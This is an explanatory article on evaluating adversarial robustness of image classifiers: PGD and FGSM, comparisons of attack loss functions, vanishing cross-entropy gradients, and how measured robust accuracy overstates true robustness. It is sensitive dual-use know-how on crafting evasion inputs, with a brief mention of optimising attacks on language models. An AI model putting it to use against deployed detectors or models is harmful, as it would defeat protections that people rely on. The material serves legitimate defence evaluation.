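# Choosing loss functions for adversarial attacks and reading robust accuracy

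## What an attack optimises and what robust accuracy counts

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a typical case in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change that people can barely see, it labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini concedes that this mistake threatens nobody, but other mistakes would. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of an attacker who slightly alters a malicious file so that a malware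 detector passes it as harmless, even though it still does its damage.

A computer can run this search only if it has a number to increase or decrease, called the attack loss. Evaluators run the same search to test a model, and the model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still gets right afterwards. If the loss guides the search poorly, the search misses adversarial examples and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

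### The classifier and the rules of the attack

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes on which much of this research relies, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. From these the network computes one raw score per class. The raw scores are the logits, z. A final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

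pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves order. To cause an error, an attacker has to get a wrong class's logit above the correct class's.

The threat model, which states the assumptions behind a claim of robustness, determines what else the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits could refute it by replacing the picture of a cat with one of a dog.

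An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, observe that researchers choose the version that makes their own result stronger, usually targeted attacks in papers that propose attacks and untargeted ones in papers that propose defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both, because in practice aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run.

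Capability usually means a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and a norm that measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 in either direction, but all 3,072 may change at once. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it sets the budget at 4/255 in L-infinity. These values come from earlier work, which chose them to keep the picture's true label the same.

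Such budgets are a rather artificial convention, since a real attacker has no particular reason to respect them. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. They acknowledge that passing doesn't prove a model will withstand realistic changes.

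An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, its weights and everything else about the defence. An attacker with query-only access can submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include the probabilities or only the winning label. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly divides attacks on a finished model's inputs into white-box and black-box. Evaluators of defences mostly assume white-box access. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The assumption is also practical, because robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

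### A loss and an optimiser

In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini says that almost all attacks, apart from those where a person talks a chatbot into misbehaving, involve two choices. The attacker chooses an objective, or loss, and an optimiser, the procedure that changes the input to increase the loss. This is also true of attacks on language models. Carlini and collaborators chose as their objective a reply that opens by agreeing to help, and they needed a different optimiser than for images because text is discrete, while pixel values vary almost continuously.

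The loss L(x′, y) takes the altered image x′ and its correct label y, and should be large when the model is wrong. Most attackers begin with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, because developers already use it to train the model. The optimiser also comes from training, and is nearly always some form of gradient descent. Carlini says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if you can train a model, you can attack it. A developer computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how the loss changes with each number in the input, and adjusts the input to increase it.

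An attack must also keep the change to the input small. As Tramèr and colleagues summarise them, Carlini and Wagner's attacks maximise L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where the second term penalises the size of the change, and search over the weight λ for the smallest change that still succeeds. The other approach drops the penalty and allows any change within a budget fixed in advance, but none outside it. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that this simpler method gets about 99% of the way to the same result, and that it is the one everybody remembers.

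### Projected gradient descent

The simpler method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. For an L-infinity budget, each step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ) )

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- xₜ is the image after t steps. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
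- ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture it consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that colour value went up slightly.
- sign keeps only the direction of each of these numbers, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), and throws away its size.
- α is the step size, the distance that each colour value moves in one step.
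- Proj, the projection, brings the result back inside the budget. For L-infinity this is plain clipping: any value more than ε away from its original goes back to the nearest allowed value, and any value outside the valid range of an image goes back to the edge of that range.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the budget limits each colour value separately. Changing one value leaves the others just as much room to change, so even a value with only a slight effect on the loss can move the full step. In symbols, among all directions v whose entries lie between −1 and 1, the product v·g with a gradient g is largest when v = sign(g). An L2 budget is shared across all the values, so the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length.

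Take a single colour value that starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Suppose that it has reached 107 and its gradient is positive. The step takes it to 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, because the other values have moved in the meantime, the next step takes it down to 106. Mądry and colleagues used these settings with seven steps during training. Seven steps of 2 could carry a value 14 away from its start, well past the budget, so the clipping does real work. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing; descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

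With a single step of size ε from the original image, and no random start, PGD becomes the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced earlier:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(x, y) )

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a method as crude as FGSM works by starting with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same as n increases, but the effect on the score grows. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the score moves by about 96 times the average weight, although no colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they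 behave linearly enough for the method to work. With a much larger budget of 0.25, FGSM altered images of handwritten digits so that one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them.

Where the loss surface curves, the best direction at the original image may be a poor one further out. PGD is the stronger attack because it recomputes the direction at every step, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only test. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that ten steps may be enough for an undefended model and that defended ones usually need between ten and 100. He added that it is often sensible to run 1,000 anyway, which takes a minute or two on a model of reasonable size.

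It is harder to know whether more steps and more starting points would eventually find a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence comes from their own networks under cross-entropy, however, and does not necessarily apply to a defence that interferes with the gradients.

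### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the best-known defence, developers attack the model as it learns and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues write this as finding the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry's group trained with FGSM at a large budget, the resulting networks had no resistance to PGD, so the group trained with PGD instead. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 gets 75.28% of images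 right under a standard set of attacks and 93.6% when they are unaltered, compared with 99.5% of unaltered images for the best ordinary classifier.

### True and measured robust accuracy

A robust accuracy figure like 75.28% needs careful reading because the term refers to two different quantities. Croce and colleagues define true robust accuracy as the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Leaving an image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations, so an image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on clean images.

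Evaluators cannot compute true robust accuracy by checking every permitted variant of each image. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image can have 17 to the power 3,072 variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. No known method is efficient in general either, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore report measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which their attack found no adversarial example.

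On the same images and within the same budget, the measured figure can equal the true one or exceed it, but never fall below it. If an image has no adversarial example within the budget, no attack will find one, so every truly robust image also counts as robust in the measurement. The measurement may also include images that do have adversarial examples which the attack missed:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images where the attack missed an existing adversarial example

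The last term is zero for a perfect attack and positive for any other. (This assumes a model that always gives the same answer to the same input; for a model with random components, the definition has to change.) Mathematical proofs of robustness, or certificates, give a lower bound on the true value, often a very pessimistic one. Occasionally this bound is close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a handwritten-digit model with a proven lower bound of 93.32% and measured 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures.

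Usually there is no useful lower bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack then makes the defence look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against several attacks at the same budget. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Only the last figure is worth quoting as the network's robustness. The gap between attacks can be far larger. In Croce and Hein's tests, one published defence had 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another.

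Robust accuracy and attack success rate can have different denominators. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and still classifies 540 correctly afterwards. Its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 54%. The attack changed 400 of the 940 initially correct images into errors, so its success rate among those images is 400/940, or 42.6%. Robust accuracy and this success rate do not add up to 100% because the 60 images the model got wrong before the attack lower its robust accuracy but are not counted in the success rate. A second model that fell from 800 correct images to 540 would also have a robust accuracy of 54%, but the attack's success rate would be only 32.5%. Papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a success rate.

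A report that a model has 54% robust accuracy raises two questions. The first is how the evaluator can make the figure trustworthy, since a poor loss or a stuck optimiser would have produced a higher one. The second is how well even a trustworthy figure measures danger, since a real attacker who fails on one image can move on to the next. Carlini suggested trying four times against a model with 70% robust accuracy in the Cognitive Revolution interview.

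## Choosing the basic loss function

PGD works with any loss that the attacker can differentiate, but on some models the choice greatly changes the measured robust accuracy. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 100-step PGD attack on 30 defended models and changed only the loss. One CIFAR-10 model had 79.12% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.07% with margin loss. On the other 29 models, the two results were within three points of each other, and cross-entropy was the stronger choice on 12 of the 30. These losses differ mostly in their gradients.

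### What each loss rewards

For an image with correct class y, cross-entropy is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It rewards any fall in the probability of the correct class, whichever wrong classes gain from it. Margin loss compares the correct class with its closest rival only:

Margin = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

The margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but no cross-entropy threshold separates wrong predictions from right ones. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest evenly, about 0.09 for each wrong class. Cross-entropy is 1.61, and the model is still right. If the correct class instead has 0.4 and one wrong class has 0.5, cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the model is wrong. An attacker who maximised cross-entropy perfectly could therefore end up with the first image and miss the second. This cannot happen with margin loss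 because, as Croce and Hein point out, the highest margin within the budget is positive if the budget contains any adversarial example.

Croce and Hein proposed a third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = (max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. The denominator keeps the loss the same when every logit is shifted by the same number or multiplied by the same positive number, neither of which affects the model's predictions. Cross-entropy and margin loss are unaffected by the shift but change with the scaling. While the model still classifies the image correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It rises when the second-largest logit gets closer to the correct class's logit or when the third-largest logit falls, so maximising it favours images on which two logits are close together and well above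 the rest. DLR needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four because it also uses the fourth-largest logit.

The most recent of the four main losses is the probability margin, from Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. It is the margin loss with probabilities in place of logits:

PM = max_{i≠y} pᵢ − p_y

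The table gives the value of each loss for a three-class model whose first class is correct. In the right-hand column, every logit is ten times larger. This scaling changes neither the model's predictions nor the images that would fool it.

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 0 | Logits 50, 30, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.000000002 |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Probability margin | −0.76 | −1.00 |

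### Why the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish

PGD uses the gradient of the loss and not its value. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits follows from the two terms in its formula. The term −z_y contributes −1 to the entry for the correct class and nothing to the others. The derivative of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is simply pᵢ. Adding the two gives

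∂CE/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂CE/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every wrong class i.

To get from the logits to the image, the chain rule multiplies each entry by the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels:

∇ₓCE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y)

Each term in this sum is the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so they are all close to zero when the model assigns the correct class a probability near 1. The gradient of the margin loss is a single term of this kind, ∇ₓz_max − ∇ₓz_y, where z_max is the largest wrong-class logit, and the weight of this term is always 1.

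With two classes, if the correct logit exceeds the other by g, the weight in the cross-entropy gradient is the probability of the wrong class, 1/(1 + exp(g)).

| Logit gap | Weight in the cross-entropy gradient | Weight in the margin gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 (2 × 10⁻⁹) | 1 |
| 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which a computer stores as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | 1 |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the weight becomes exactly zero once the gap exceeds about 104. Rounding distorts the gradient at much smaller gaps too. At a gap of 20, p_y already rounds to exactly 1 because the format holds only about seven significant digits. The entry for the correct class, p_y − 1, is then zero, while the entry for the wrong class is still 2 × 10⁻⁹. The attack therefore still changes the input to raise the wrong class, but not to lower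 the correct one.

A small but nonzero gradient does not weaken an L-infinity PGD attack, because PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, and the sign of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is +1, just like the sign of 2. In the two-class case, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by a positive number, so without rounding the two losses produce identical steps. But if a gradient entry rounds to zero, its sign is also zero and the corresponding colour value does not move. If every entry rounds to zero, the attack stays at its starting point for all 100 steps. Multiplying the loss by a million after the rounding does not help, and a random restart helps only if it lands somewhere with a smaller gap.

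The remedy is to shrink the logits before softmax. Dividing them all by 10 turns a gap of 120 into 12 and raises the probability of the wrong class to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is enough to give the gradient a sign. Croce and Hein tried this on the CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, which also produced the 39-point difference in Yu's comparison. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved almost nothing. After rescaling, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy. Defensive distillation, an early defence, can cause a similar problem of zero gradients because it makes a network's logits roughly 100 times larger.

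Margin loss avoids the problem because it contains no exponentials. But it still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. They introduced DLR to address this.

In the untargeted attacks discussed so far, the gradient is weakest at the start, when the model is most confident. A targeted attack instead maximises log p_t, the log-probability of a chosen wrong class t. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is 1 − p_t, which is nearly 1 at the start and shrinks only after the model has become confident in the target. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) proves this for general networks and also shows that taking the sign of the gradient does not help once the gradient has reached zero. An evaluator who targets each wrong class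 in turn with cross-entropy can therefore defeat a model with enormous logits, provided that the code computes the loss directly from the logits. Code that first computes p_t and then takes its logarithm loses the gradient, because p_t rounds to zero.

If the gradient fades once the attack succeeds, it matters little to someone who only wants to count errors. It matters more in a transfer attack, where the attacker builds the example on one model and uses it against another they cannot inspect. An example that barely fools the first model may not fool the second. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that under targeted cross-entropy, the target class's logit lead stopped growing at around 10, however long the attack ran. When the logits were divided by 5 or 20, the lead kept growing and more of the examples transferred.

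### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The preference for logits goes back to a comparison that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. Their setting differed from PGD in two ways that affect how far the results carry over. The attacks were targeted, and they used the penalty form instead of a fixed budget, here with the weight c on the objective:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the L2 distance. The objective f should be zero or negative exactly when the model predicts the target class. A large c gives more weight to reaching the target class than to staying close to the original.

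Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on 1,000 random instances. On each instance, they used 20 steps of binary search to find the best c, running 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for every value of c. They also tried three ways of keeping pixel values in the valid range. The numbers below are for the method they adopted, which writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, so every w gives a valid pixel. The images are handwritten digits from MNIST, and the target is a wrong class chosen at random, which the paper calls the average case.

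| Objective | Mean L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| 2. Highest other probability minus target probability, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| 3. A smoothed version of objective 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| 4. 0.5 minus target probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| 5. A logarithm of the target probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| 6. Highest other logit minus target logit, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
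| 7. A smoothed version of objective 6 | 3.53 | 100% |

(The paper's formula for objective 5 takes the logarithm of a negative number, so it must contain a misprint.)

The logit margin, objective 6, performed best. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed changes about 25% larger. The difference was similar for the hardest target class, with distortions of 7.76 for cross-entropy and 6.03 for the logit margin. The low distortions of objectives 2 and 3 are misleading because the averages cover only successful attacks, which were presumably the easier ones.

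Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst-performing objective, but their table supports this only among the objectives that always succeeded. The three objectives based on plain probabilities failed on around half of the instances, which for most purposes is far worse than needing a somewhat larger perturbation, as cross-entropy did.

They attribute the differences to the difficulty of choosing c. Moving away from the original image increases the distance term, so the attack moves only if c times the gradient of f outweighs that increase. They found that as an image changes into an adversarial example, the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The attack needs a c of about a million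 to leave the flat part. A little further on, a c of about 2 would be enough, and with c still at a million the attack moves in whatever direction reduces f fastest, regardless of distance. No single c suits both ends of the path. With logits, the slope is roughly constant, so one c works throughout.

This explanation fits objective 4 well, and the average c that the search chose for it was 10⁶. It fits cross-entropy less well, although Carlini and Wagner apply it to both and report the measured gradients as those of cross-entropy. By the derivative above, targeted cross-entropy has nearly its full gradient at the start. One would expect a value of 2⁻²⁰ from the probability itself, not from its logarithm. Cross-entropy did need extra distortion, but the cause is less clear than the paper suggests.

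Cross-entropy did better than the logit margin in a later experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples on an undefended ImageNet network and equalised the total change per step across losses. Cross-entropy needed 55 steps on average to reach the target class, compared with 95 for the logit margin, and also needed the smallest total L2 change. Using the sign of the cross-entropy gradient took 116 steps. Without the equalisation, the sign version had looked fastest, at 80 steps, because it made larger changes. Their margin loss also required the target class to lead by 20, which may have counted against it. Even so, the advantage of logits in Carlini and Wagner's experiment doesn't seem to hold generally.

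### Comparisons on defended models

Most evaluators now fix the budget in advance, which removes c from the problem. Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, margin and DLR in this setting on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. They used ordinary PGD with several step sizes and Auto-PGD, their own version, which adjusts the step size during the attack. The table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 models, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

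| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary PGD (with momentum) | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Cross-entropy did four or five points worse on average than margin and DLR loss, and much of that gap comes from a few models on which the cross-entropy attack failed almost completely. Margin and DLR loss have similar averages. The argument for DLR is that on individual models, margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

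Cross-entropy was the strongest loss against defences with random components. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases with Auto-PGD, and cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR in all nine, for example 11.69% against 15.88%. They don't explain this result, but it was one reason they kept cross-entropy in AutoAttack, their standard suite of attacks.

Yu and colleagues also found less support for DLR than the averages suggest. Across their 30 models, DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on 17, weaker on 12 and tied on one. On the Atzmon defence, where invariance to scale should help most, DLR gave a robust accuracy of 45.10%, while plain margin loss gave 40.07%. Cross-entropy was stronger than both margin loss and DLR on all five handwritten-digit models, though by less than a percentage point.

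### Probability margin and rescaled cross-entropy

In Xie and colleagues' tests, their probability margin loss beat cross-entropy, margin and DLR on all 29 adversarially trained models. These were the leading models on RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and eleven for ImageNet. Compared with the best of the three older losses, it lowered measured robust accuracy by between 0.03 and 1.56 points, and by an average of 1.22 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The result is surprising because the probability margin is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's objective 2, which succeeded only 44% of the time.

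The formulas suggest why. The logit margin is exactly the sum of an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy, since log p_max − log p_y equals z_max − z_y. The gradient of the probability margin combines the same two parts with changing weights:

∇ₓPM = p_y · ∇ₓCE + p_max · ∇ₓ log p_max

While the model still gives the correct class a fairly high probability, p_y is the larger weight and the attack pushes towards several wrong classes at once. As the probability of the runner-up, the most likely wrong class, approaches p_y, the contributions of all the other classes cancel out and the attack concentrates on the runner-up. Plain cross-entropy keeps pushing towards many classes even close to the decision boundary. Margin loss targets only the current runner-up, even when another class might be easier to reach.

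The probability margin's gradient still vanishes when the model is very confident. With two classes, its weight is 2p_y(1 − p_y), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at a logit gap of 20 and zero at a gap of 120. The loss performs well in Xie's tests because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients don't shrink its steps, and because adversarially trained models are seldom extremely confident. Neither reason held in 2016. Cross-entropy had not stalled completely on any of the 29 models. The result is therefore a reason to revise the preference for logit-based losses on well-behaved, adversarially trained models under a fixed budget, but not on models with extreme logits.

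There is also a rival that does better in most of the same tests. Yu and Xu had earlier proposed dividing all logits by the gap between the two largest before computing cross-entropy:

Rescaled CE = CE(z / Δ, y), with Δ = z_π1 − z_π2

The attack updates Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The gap between the top two classes is then always 1, whatever the scale of the logits, so with two classes the weight is always about 0.27 while the model is right. Weng and colleagues use the same division for transfer attacks. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, this loss beat plain cross-entropy and margin loss on 29 of 30 models each. Yu co-invented the loss, but Xie and colleagues, who were promoting a competitor, got a similar result with plain PGD, where rescaled cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than the probability margin on 28 of their 29 models.

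The table shows four of those models, each under 100 steps of PGD. The names in brackets are network architectures.

| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | Rescaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (RWRN-70-16) | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% | 71.25% |
| CIFAR-100 (WRN-70-16) | 48.19% | 43.93% | 43.90% | 43.66% | 43.03% |
| ImageNet (Swin-L) | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% | 57.58% |
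| ImageNet (a mixture of classifiers) | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% | 62.53% |

The only exception is the defence in the last row, which blends the outputs of several classifiers through a nonlinear formula. Both versions of cross-entropy do badly on it. The ImageNet results also weaken the older case against cross-entropy. It gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on 8 of the 11 models, and a lower one than margin loss on 3.

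Yu and colleagues attribute the success of rescaling to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the Atzmon defence, where rescaling cut the measured accuracy from 79.12% to 40.15%, but less so for the usual gain of two or three points. Margin loss avoids exponentials and should be at least as safe from underflow, yet rescaled cross-entropy beat it almost everywhere. A more likely reason is that rescaling, like the probability margin, changes how the attack distributes its effort. As Δ shrinks near the boundary, dividing by it increases the distance to every class except the top two, so the attack concentrates on the runner-up. Yu and colleagues' newer version, which computes an optimal scale at each step, changed the results by less than 0.2 points on every model, so the exact scale doesn't seem to matter much.

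Xie and colleagues also built a full attack around their loss. It spends the first 25 of its 100 steps on only one of the two probabilities and the rest on the difference. For most of the 29 models, it came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack in about 3% of the time. Gains of a fraction of a point are worth having when ranking defences that are similarly close, but they matter much less when testing whether a defence works at all, since 39 points were at stake in the Atzmon case.

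### The first and second loss to try

Cross-entropy, computed directly from the logits in at least 32-bit arithmetic, is a good loss to start with. It is already in the training code, is competitive on most models, and has the best record on defences with random components. A second run of the same attack should use margin loss, which needs one extra line of code and protects against the worst known failure of cross-entropy. An image should count as robust only if both attacks fail on it, because two attacks that succeed on similar numbers of images often succeed on different ones.

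If cross-entropy and margin loss give robust accuracies within a few points of each other, the choice of loss probably isn't limiting the attack, though rescaled cross-entropy or the probability margin may lower robust accuracy by another point or two. If cross-entropy leaves a much higher robust accuracy than margin loss, it is worth checking the size of the logits and how many gradient entries are exactly zero. On a two-class model, DLR is undefined and the other losses all give the same gradient signs, so a large difference between them can only come from rounding.

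## Why to begin with the simplest loss

Researchers who test a new defence often write losses much longer than cross-entropy or margin loss, with a separate term for each part of the defence. Experienced attackers advise starting with something simpler. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that "the simplest possible objective is usually the best", because a simple loss is easy to debug and gets an attacker "90% of the way there". Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated thirteen published defences, followed a similar rule: "we add additional complexity only when simpler attacks fail". Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' developers had designed.

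### What a failed attack tells the evaluator

Anyone can verify a successful attack, whatever loss produced it, by running the model on the altered image and checking that the answer is wrong and the change is within the budget. A failed attack is ambiguous because the evaluator sees the same high robust accuracy whether the model is robust on that image or the attack is faulty. The fault could be a bug, a badly chosen weight or a loss that sends the search in the wrong direction.

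Every term added to a loss is another possible source of error. Two terms can pull the image in different directions, so the attacker has to choose how to weight them. A loss with four terms has three relative weights, and trying every combination of ten values for each takes 1,000 runs. The developers of one of the thirteen defences attacked it with a four-term loss and missed adversarial examples that a simpler attack then found.

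Settings other than the loss can weaken an attack as much. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each one 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. Its optimality score is 100% if an attack finds, for every image, the smallest successful change that any attack in the benchmark found. For changes measured by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while a copy in a popular software library scored about 26%. The copy made five random starts by default instead of the original's one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller limits on the change.

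Some invented numbers show how such faults affect the meaning of a failure. Suppose an evaluator gives a defence a 20% chance of being robust before any test, and each component of an attack has a 10% chance of a fault that makes the whole attack fail. Against a defence that isn't robust, an attack with one component fails 10% of the time and an attack with five components fails 41% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the defence is robust, given that the attack failed, is

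one component: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 71%

five components: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.41) = 38%

This calculation overstates how informative the simple attack's failure is, because the attack may also fail if it doesn't account for something important about the defence. If there is a 30% chance of that, the simple attack fails on a weak defence 37% of the time, and the 71% drops to 40%. Its failure is then hardly more informative than the complicated attack's.

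The stronger reason to start simple is that a failed attack is easier to diagnose when the evaluator has one component to examine instead of five. Tramèr and colleagues report from experience that it is easy to learn the correct lesson when a simple technique fails, whereas the failure of a complex one forces the attacker to think of several explanations and test each of them.

### From a distance penalty to a fixed budget

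PGD does without the weight c, which Carlini and Wagner's attack uses to balance misclassification against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits, using the logit margin as the objective. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes than necessary. Their full search for c takes 200,000 steps per image. Most runs had nearly converged after 1,000 steps, so a shorter search would often have been enough, but even that would take far more than the 100 steps of a typical PGD run.

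The penalty caused a further problem for L-infinity attacks. The gradient of the L-infinity norm reduces only the colour value that has changed most. Suppose one value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The penalty shrinks the first change while the second grows past it, then shrinks the second while the first grows again, and the attack makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner solved this by penalising every change above a threshold. They started the threshold at 1 and lowered it by 10% after each round in which all the changes stayed below it. They also had to search for c, starting with a very low value and doubling it until the attack worked.

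PGD replaces all of this with clipping. The attacker still chooses a step size and a number of steps, but no longer has to balance two goals. The loss can stay the same. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss on their CIFAR-10 network and measured 46.8% robust accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% for cross-entropy after 20.

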